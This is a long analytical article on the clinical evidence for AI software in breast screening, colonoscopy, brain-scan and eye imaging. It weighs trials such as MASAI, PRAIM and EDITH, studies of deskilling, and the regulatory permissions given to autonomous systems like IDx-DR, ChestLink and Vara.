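The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call the new procedure non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of 20%, a ratio of 1.20. The upper limit of 1.18 is just below that, so the procedure passed. The trial did not establish a reduction, which would have required an upper limit below 1.00.

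The p-value of 0.41 leads to the same conclusion. If the two procedures left equally many interval cancers, about 41% of such trials would show a gap at least this large. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For 100,000 women, that range runs from 70 fewer interval cancers to 28 more.

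The pass also depended on the margin, since the same data would have failed with a margin of 15%. A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and a screening programme has to decide whether to accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings. Accepting it seems reasonable, particularly where radiologists are scarce, because the best estimate is a small decrease in interval cancers.

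The university also reported larger reductions in the more dangerous interval cancers: 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 large ones against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions. Even the last gap, the widest in relative terms, would arise by chance more than one time in ten. All three counts were lower with AI, but they mostly cover the same women, so they are not independent evidence.

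MASAI was too small to show whether the software reduces interval cancers. If the software really cuts them from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the reduction.

### What the extra cancers were

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because any overdiagnosed cancers found at screening also raise sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply about 338 cancers found at screening with the software and 262 without. If the software group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from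 finding more cancers at screening.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so may be cancers that later screening would have found, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial has not followed the women long enough to tell these apart.

In-situ cancers are a likely source of overdiagnosis because they have not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, and some never will. Figures reported by AuntMinnie work out to 68 in-situ cancers found at screening with the software and 45 without. Sensitivity for these cancers did not improve, at 90.7% with the software and 91.8% without, because they rarely appear between screens in either group. Of the 76 extra cancers found with the software, 23 were in situ and 53 were invasive.

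An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and concludes that they suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is plausible for many of them but less convincing for the 23 in-situ cancers, and even a small invasive cancer might never have harmed an older woman. None of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

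The next screening round could help explain the extra cancers. If the software group then has fewer cancers to find, the software had mostly brought diagnoses forward. If the group's total stays higher for many years, some of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

### Other live studies of mammography

ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023 by Karin Dembrower and colleagues in Stockholm, was a paired study. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. Any examination the software scored above a set level went to a consensus discussion, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found.

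*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The software as the only reader found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both results were non-inferior to those of two radiologists. Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher, told AuntMinnie that software could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". The results support replacing only the reads, because radiologists still held the consensus discussion, including for cases that only the software had flagged.

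The 4% gain is much smaller than MASAI's 29% and closer to the result of the AIMS arbitration test, in which replacing the second reader led to about 2.5% more cancers recalled. One possible reason is that the MASAI radiologists saw the software's marks while reading, whereas in the other two studies the first reader worked without them and the software's flags had to be upheld in a later discussion. This is only a guess, because the programs and populations also differed.

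In South Korea, one radiologist reads each mammogram, and the AI-STREAM study (2025) tested whether software helps that radiologist. In this prospective study at several centres, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.01 without it, an increase of 13.8%, with no significant change in recalls. The result supports giving software to a radiologist who reads alone, but it provides little evidence on whether software can replace one of two readers.

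The systematic review also pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, and gets a detection ratio of 1.13 with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. The interval includes 1, so the pooled result does not rule out that the software has no effect. The reviewers advise against using the figure because the three studies tested different uses of the software: sorting the workload, replacing a reader and helping a lone reader. An average across these uses does not describe any procedure that a clinic could adopt.

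The Scottish GEMINI study compared seventeen screening workflows that used AI software at different points and with different cut-offs. It covered 10,889 women in the Grampian region and used a program called Mia, whose maker, Kheiron, took part in the research. The announcement *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the best workflow used the software twice, first in place of the second reader and then as an extra check on cases the readers had cleared. This workflow found 10.4% more cancers, reduced the workload by more than 30% and did not increase recalls. Affected women could also have heard within 3 days instead of 14.

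The extra cancers were found in women whom doctors examined, but the workload savings were simulated. If ordinary screening found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, as it did in AIMS, the 10.4% increase amounts to only about nine women. Picking the best of seventeen workflows on the same data tends to overstate its benefit, so the gain would probably be smaller in another group of women. GEMINI is more useful for choosing which workflows to test in a trial than for deciding whether to adopt one. The UK's screening committee does not currently recommend the software. PRAIM, a much larger German study, did not assign women at random.

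### Trials in colonoscopy and a null result

Researchers have also run randomised trials of software that highlights growths on the live video during a colonoscopy. The researchers measure the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two such trials. In Repici and colleagues' trial of 685 patients, the share was 40.4% without the software and 54.8% with it. In Wang and colleagues' trial of 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% without the software to 29.1% with it.

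Harmless findings are a problem here too. In Repici's trial, the software mainly helped doctors find more adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, and most small adenomas never become cancers. Removing them may still prevent some cancers, but neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. Doctors using software in Wang's trial also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than doctors working without it in Repici's, so one hospital's detection rate with a program doesn't show how much the program helped.

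Randomised trials have not always favoured the software. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference to doctors' diagnoses (p = 0.60). With only 50 doctors, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also used written cases rather than patients, so it is weaker evidence about care than MASAI. The result still shows why trials are necessary. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the doctors who used it, and a hospital that knew only GPT-4's score might have expected doctors using it to do nearly as well.

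### EDITH

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), the largest trial so far, began inviting women in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 UK sites over three years, starting in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Women can opt out.

The trial registry's record, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives the design. Each day's clinic is randomly assigned to one of three procedures:

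- Two human readers, as now.
- One human reader, followed by the software in place of the second.
- Software first, then one human reader if the score is low and two if it is high. Cases with a very high score always go to arbitration.

In every group, at least one specialist looks at each image, and people make the final decision. Each site's program is also chosen at random from the approved ones, which come from four companies, so the results will not depend on a single product. Women whose images the software cannot read are still analysed in the group assigned to their clinic day, so the analysis measures what the procedure would achieve for everyone who attends.

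The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short period at each site when two specialists read every image and the software may read it too, so that staff can check the system and get used to its results. This period may be too short to confirm the cut-offs, given what happened in London, but the researchers also plan to develop a way to monitor the software after any national rollout.

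Under EDITH's strict limit on recalls, a software procedure passes only if the researchers can rule out an increase of more than two recalls per 1,000 women. The margin in the AIMS studies would have allowed about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

For cancers found, the record specifies a difference of at least 1 per 1,000, chosen to match MASAI. Taken literally, this means the researchers must show that the true difference is at least that large. With about 220,000 women in each group, they would have to observe a difference of roughly 1.5 per 1,000, slightly more than MASAI's 1.4. More likely, the researchers used 1 per 1,000 to decide how many women they needed, in which case an observed difference of just over 0.5 per 1,000 would be enough to show an improvement.

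The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so the first results will cover detection and recalls. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026) reports that Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, wants to avoid overdiagnosing minor changes that would never cause symptoms. But a higher detection rate cannot show whether the trial has avoided overdiagnosis. The researchers will later count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screen. If enrolment runs until late 2029, the last women enrolled will be due for that screen in late 2032.

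Even then, EDITH may not confirm a reduction as small as 12%. In AIMS, about 2.9 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer. At that rate, the trial would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a reduction of about 15% in each software group, and could easily miss a smaller one. Combining the two groups would improve the odds a little.

The Department of Health and Social Care announced the trial in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), which stated that the technology "enables just one" specialist to do the work of two "safely and efficiently". Whitaker objected that if this were already known, the trial would be pointless. NHS England's 2026 announcement is more careful and presents the claim as the question to be tested.

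The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Its president, Stephen Harden, told LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, while their number has grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years. His predecessor, Katharine Halliday, had already cited a projected 40% shortfall of consultant radiologists by 2028 in The Independent's *Major trial launched to explore how AI could transform breast cancer screening*.

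The shortage will therefore be worst before the interval-cancer results arrive, and the NHS may have to decide whether to introduce the software based on detection and recalls alone. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce it based on MASAI's results.

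## Records of systems in routine use

Clinics that already use the software keep records on far more patients than most trials could recruit. These records also show how doctors use the software when nobody tells them how, and they can reveal side effects that a trial was not designed to detect. But nobody assigned the patients at random. In breast screening, for example, the women whose radiologists used the software may already have been more or less likely to have cancer than other women.

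### The first mammography software

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of mammography software, long before anyone knew whether it helped in practice. CAD marked suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist would look at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. By 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

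Early tests had given some grounds for optimism. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 reading test, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD's marks, 17 of the 19 found more of the cancers, but all 19 also recalled more women. Their combined sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. If the same changes occurred among 10,000 screened women, 70 of them with cancer, radiologists using CAD would find about 7 more cancers and raise about 700 more false alarms.

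Records from ordinary practice showed worse results. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported that radiologists at American clinics between 1998 and 2002 were less accurate overall with CAD than without it. A 2011 study found that CAD led to more recalls without raising sensitivity or catching invasive tumours at an earlier stage.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a gap that chance could explain, according to Radiology Monthly's *Computer-Aided Detection did not improve Digital Screening Mammography's Diagnostic Accuracy* (2015). Specificity did not differ either. Radiologists found only in-situ cancer more often with CAD, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement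 in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*.

These comparisons were not randomised, so a small benefit might not have shown up if clinics without CAD had better radiologists. A large benefit would have been hard to miss in 625,000 mammograms. Seventeen years after the approval, Fenton argued in a commentary, which MDedge reprinted in part, that Congress should end Medicare payment for CAD and that society should hold back broad spending on new medical technology until large studies prove that it works.

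### Which of CAD's problems remain

CAD looked for features that engineers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks, while current networks learn their own. CAD was also far less selective. In the 2003 test it placed an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer, but it marked the cancer's location in only 16 of the 31 cases with cancer. Radiologists had good reason to ignore most of those marks. By contrast, radiologists in the German study described below saw an alert in 0.9% of examinations.

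The problems that came from people and payment remain. The AIMS panels overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer, and a correct mark doesn't help unless someone acts on it. A gain in a reading test may still disappear in practice, and insurers can still start paying before anyone checks whether it has. Part of the increase in detection in MASAI came from in-situ cancers, as it did with CAD.

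### PRAIM

The largest record of current mammography software comes from PRAIM, a German study in which 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). After exclusions, 461,818 women remained.

In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination, and every woman whom either one flags goes to a consensus conference. The Vara MG software tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" on the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judges one of the most suspicious examinations clear, the software then shows an alert that marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

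Radiologists chose between the company's viewer and their usual one for each examination. A woman was in the software group if at least one of the two radiologists who read her examination used the company's viewer.

| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
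| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The study's abstract reports adjusted figures of 17.6% more cancers with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and 2.5% fewer recalls (from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). In the raw counts, the software group had about 8% more cancers and 16% more recalls. The claim that radiologists found more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends on the adjustment.

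### What free choice did to the comparison

Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing a viewer. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the company's viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the company's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same program. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the software group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the other group. The group without the software had a disproportionate share of the cancers, which made the software look less useful than it was.

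The researchers had not planned for this and had to change their analysis when they learned of it during data collection. For each examination, they estimated the probability e that it would be read with the software, based on who the radiologists were and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then weighted examinations read with the software by 1 − e and those read without it by e.

If a pair of radiologists uses the software for 900 of 1,000 normal-tagged examinations, each of those 900 counts as 0.1 and each of the other 100 as 0.9, so both groups contribute 90. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used the software receive little weight, because nearly all their examinations fall in one group, which leaves little to compare. The weighting lowered the recall rate in the software group from 44.5 to 37.4 per 1,000, presumably because the radiologists who used the software most also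 recalled the most women.

The result changed little when Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round. They then ran a placebo analysis, applying the same method where the software could have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. They concluded that no bias remained, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the result is also consistent with a bias of 10%, more than half of the reported effect.

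The tag is also a crude measure of suspicion, since examinations without one ranged from slightly doubtful to obviously cancerous. If radiologists tended to read the most suspicious of these in their ordinary viewer, the group without software would still have too many cancers after the adjustment, which would hide some of the software's benefit.

The alert counts provide evidence that does not depend on weighting. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be too strong, because each woman had a second reader, who might have flagged some of the cancers anyway.

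The "normal" tags may have had the opposite effect. Among women whose examinations were tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with the software and 25 in 107,164 without it, nearly twice the rate. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, so the tag may have made them less careful. But the cancer counts are so small that chance could just about explain the difference in detection, and the two groups had different mixes of radiologists.

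### The extra cancers and the company's part

Most of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM were in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection of grade 3 cancers, the most aggressive invasive ones, fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. That fall may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups, but screening is meant to find more of these cancers. Interval cancers would help to show whether the extra detection did any good, but the researchers could not yet count them when the paper was published.

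Vara, the Berlin company that makes the program, employs three of the paper's 14 authors. It also monitored the program's predictions during the study and updated the software ten times. The researchers have published the anonymised data and their code, so outsiders can redo the weighting, which is a better safeguard than most studies of commercial software offer. Still, they end the paper by calling for "urgent efforts" to write the software into screening guidelines, and the evidence does not justify that urgency without data on interval cancers.

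A smaller study from Hungary avoided the problem of choice. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) used software as an extra reader on top of ordinary double reading, so they could compare the two procedures on the same women. With the extra reader, screening found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Several of the researchers also worked for Kheiron, which made the software.

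### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Doctors who get used to software may become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had joined a trial in which polyp-detection software was on for some days and off for others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from software-free days in the three months after.

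Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

However, the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload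 could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The suspended screening examinations had left room for the extra patients, which weakens the workload objection. A change in the mix of patients is harder to rule out, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.

On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern would appear if doctors had lost some skill and the software made up for part of the loss, or if these patients had fewer adenomas.

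If the loss of skill is real, someone who saw only the later months would overestimate the software's benefit, concluding that it had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit in the same way, because doctors in the comparison group were also using the software on other patients.

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether the change is a loss. They argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off.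 In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own study hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian follow-up found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again, and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

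| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The apparent lasting gain in the 36.3% figure almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps most often at the start did 71% of the group's colonoscopies in the last phase, compared with 41% in the first.

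This result does not refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. Even a temporary loss matters when a hospital's software fails without warning, because the doctors will have been using it until it failed.

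A separate worry is that trainees may never learn to search unaided. The little evidence so far is reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### Aneurysms on brain scans

Outside screening, patients usually have a scan because a doctor already suspects something. *Real-World Study* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a September 2026 study from Northwell Health, an American hospital group. The study ran Aidoc's program for detecting brain aneurysms on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels that radiologists were reading in ordinary practice. The radiologists did not see the program's results.

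The published percentages work out to these numbers:

| | Aneurysms found (of 195) | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 140 | 71.8% | 11 |
| Program | 165 | 84.6% | 46 |

The program found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, and the radiologists found 30 that the program had missed. These and the 110 that both found make up all 195, so the researchers seem to have counted only aneurysms that at least one of them had flagged. If both missed some of the same aneurysms, both sensitivities are too high.

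The announcement describes the 55 extra aneurysms as a 39% increase in detection, but radiologists would gain that much only if they accepted every correct flag. If they dismissed 30% of them, as radiologists in one hospital system at first did with lung clots flagged by software, the gain would be about 28%. They would also have to review up to 46 false alarms. Finding more aneurysms does not always help patients, because many small ones never burst and treatment has risks.

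The study still supports Langlotz's argument that people and software miss different things, but it did not test whether radiologists can use that difference.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop neural networks, said AI would soon replace radiologists and people should stop training them. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown since then. British hospitals are worried about having too few radiologists.

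Hinton was closer to right about accuracy, since some programs now find more cancers than a single radiologist. But he was wrong about the consequences, because reading mammograms is only one of a radiologist's many tasks. Radiologists also perform biopsies, advise other doctors and compare new scans with old ones.

Semafor attributes the growth to software making radiologists more effective, which increased demand for them. That can happen if cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans. But if software cut readings by 44%, as in MASAI, it would take 79% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Software probably has not saved nearly that much work so far. In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged as normal, and examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds. A general increase in scanning probably explains more of the growth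 than software does.

Screening is likely to expand. Eisemann and colleagues note that recent guidelines also recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies. Extending a programme from ages 50 to 69 to ages 45 to 74 would cover 50% more years of age. With 44% fewer readings per examination, the total number of readings would fall by only about 16%.

In 2026 the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with software if regulations allowed. He also said that software was better than people at spotting breast cancer. None of the records of routine use described here tests his proposal, because radiologists read every scan in all of them. The closest evidence is a calculation from PRAIM. If the software alone had cleared every examination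 it tagged as normal, the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation leaves out any cancers in those examinations that both the radiologists and the software missed.

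## What regulators have let software decide alone

The New York hospital chief said he could replace radiologists with software only if regulations changed, but regulators already let software issue a few kinds of results without a specialist checking them. Each permission means that a regulator judged the software good enough for one stated use, mostly on evidence from its maker. It doesn't show that the software outperforms specialists, because a maker can win permission by meeting a fixed target without testing any specialists.

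### Sorting, advising and deciding

Triage software only changes the order in which specialists work. The FDA cleared BriefCase-Triage, for example, to flag CT scans with a suspected blood clot in the lungs so that specialists can read them sooner. Advisory software, including most mammography programs, marks or grades what it finds. Some newer programs draft the report. In June 2026 the FDA gave one of these, Aidoc's First Read, a "breakthrough" designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow the company to sell the program.

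An autonomous system issues a result that no specialist has checked. Software can replace one specialist without being autonomous. In October 2025, for example, Vara received a European certificate for its mammography program to act as an independent second reader, while a radiologist still reads every examination.

Counts of authorised devices combine all these kinds. GigHz (2026), a company whose founder led the study, reports that the FDA's public list had 1,430 AI-enabled devices by December 2025, 331 of them added that year. The FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of them. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives a total of 1,524 by March 2026. The list is incomplete, and it records permissions rather than use or benefit to patients.

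### Diabetic eye disease in American clinics

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, the disease that Gulshan's network detected in stored photographs. Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each retina, and the program reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only one model of camera. The clinic refers patients to an eye specialist if the result is positive or if the program still cannot produce a result after another attempt. It advises everyone else to repeat the test later.

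The decision rested on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). At least one of the researchers worked for the system's maker. The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images to provide the reference standard.

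Of the 819 patients with usable results from both, 198 had more than mild disease. The program flagged 173 of them (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The researchers had deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and after correcting for this they put sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. The targets they had discussed with the FDA were 85% and 82.5%. The sensitivity estimate met its target, but its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%.

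A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by beginners, and a less selectively chosen group of patients. They did not test eye specialists. They cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale, but those studies involved different patients.

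None of the 25 patients the program missed had the more severe grades of retinopathy. But the program does not check for other eye diseases, and it did not flag six patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces the FDA's reasoning. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test can catch what an earlier one missed, and a specialist examines everyone with a positive result. The FDA also counted on patients seeing an eye doctor every year, as guidelines recommend. That last safeguard is weak. Malvina Eydelman of the FDA told *Retinal Physician* that about half of people with diabetes do not go every year. These patients benefit most from the software but are the least likely to have a specialist catch its mistakes. Still, many of them would otherwise have no examination at all, so a test that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement,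 provided a negative result doesn't discourage them from seeing an eye doctor later.

The maker also accepts contractual liability for the program's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray by itself if it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal and leaves all others to a radiologist. A CE mark indicates that a product complies with European law, and an independent organisation called a notified body must first assess riskier medical devices. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* called ChestLink the first approved imaging program to make diagnoses autonomously, although IDx-DR had come four years earlier. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* uses the term "partial autonomy"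 instead, which seems fairer.

Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains why the company's program reports only normal X-rays. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings and know things about the patient that the image does not show, so Oxipit limited the program to X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. At each new hospital, the program first runs on old images to estimate how many it could report. People then check its reports for a period before it works alone.

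Oxipit claims a sensitivity of 99% for its ChestLink software and no clinically relevant errors in pilots that covered more than 500,000 X-rays. The best outside test is *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a Danish study in which Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients, according to AuntMinnie. The software could have reported 28.0% of the normal X-rays on its own, or 7.8% of all the X-rays, according to HealthDay (2023). HealthDay also reports that two of the researchers had financial ties to the device industry.

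Plesner said that the program made no major mistake and was more sensitive than board-certified radiologists. The comparison favors the program because it passed 72% of the normal X-rays on to a person. A radiologist who flagged 72% of healthy patients would also miss very little. The program cleared only 7.8% of the sample, or about 120 X-rays. Even with no major mistakes in 120, the true rate of major mistakes could be as high as 2.5%.

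ChestLink saves more work when more of a hospital's X-rays are normal. In the Danish sample, only about 28% were. The share the program could report was higher among outpatients, at 11.6% (RSNA, 2023). Oxipit (2022) describes a Finnish preprint on 10,000 primary care X-rays, in which the program had a sensitivity of 99.8% and cleared 36.4% of the normal images. If 80% of a clinic's X-rays are normal, which Oxipit gives as the upper end for primary care, clearing them at the same rate would remove about 29% of all X-rays from the radiologists' workload.

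### Vara's certificate for mammograms

In September 2026 Vara announced that its software was the first in the world certified to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company has not said which notified body assessed the software. Vara is therefore the only source for the certificate's terms.

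Vara says the permission covers organised population screening, not women with symptoms. The software may report examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads all the others. A system called ATMON monitors each site's cut-off, mammography machines, recall rate and cancer detection. Vara says the system returns a site to full reading by radiologists if these move outside set limits.

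Neither announcement gives an accuracy figure for this use. Vara cites PRAIM, in which radiologists read every examination, and RT Medical notes that nobody has published a peer-reviewed study of the software clearing women alone in live screening. PRAIM does allow a rough estimate. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, about 57% of the total, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them. If the certified version uses the same threshold, it would miss those 45, which were under 2% of all the cancers found. It would also miss any that the radiologists overlooked, a number nobody yet knows.

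ATMON would probably have detected that Google's program was flagging too many women in London. It is much less likely to detect extra missed cancers. An average PRAIM site screened about 23,000 women a year. At the rates above, the software would clear 13,000 of them, including about two with a cancer that radiologists would have found. If the software missed twice as many of these cancers, there would be four or five, and most would be found only as interval cancers or at the next screen. Having radiologists check a random sample would not help much, since 1,000 cleared examinations would usually include no such cancer.

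### Why permissions began with these tasks

| System | What it decides alone | Share of patients it clears alone | Disease among those it clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether to refer a patient | 68% (581 of 852 in the trial) | 25 of 581 (4.3%) |
| ChestLink | That an X-ray is normal | 8% in the Danish sample | No major mistake in about 120 |
| Vara | That a mammogram is normal | 57%, if it works as in PRAIM | 45 of 262,055 (0.02%), counting only cancers that radiologists found |

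The FDA accepted an error rate for retinopathy software that would be too high for any breast screening programme. About one in 23 patients whom IDx-DR cleared had more than mild disease, but a patient with moderate retinopathy usually has time for another test. The accuracy that software needs before it can work alone therefore depends on what happens to the patients it misdiagnoses.

Regulators can more easily authorise software for a narrow task because a single yes-or-no question can have a reference standard, a performance target and a trial of manageable size. A full chest X-ray report may cover dozens of findings, and radiologists would disagree about some of them.

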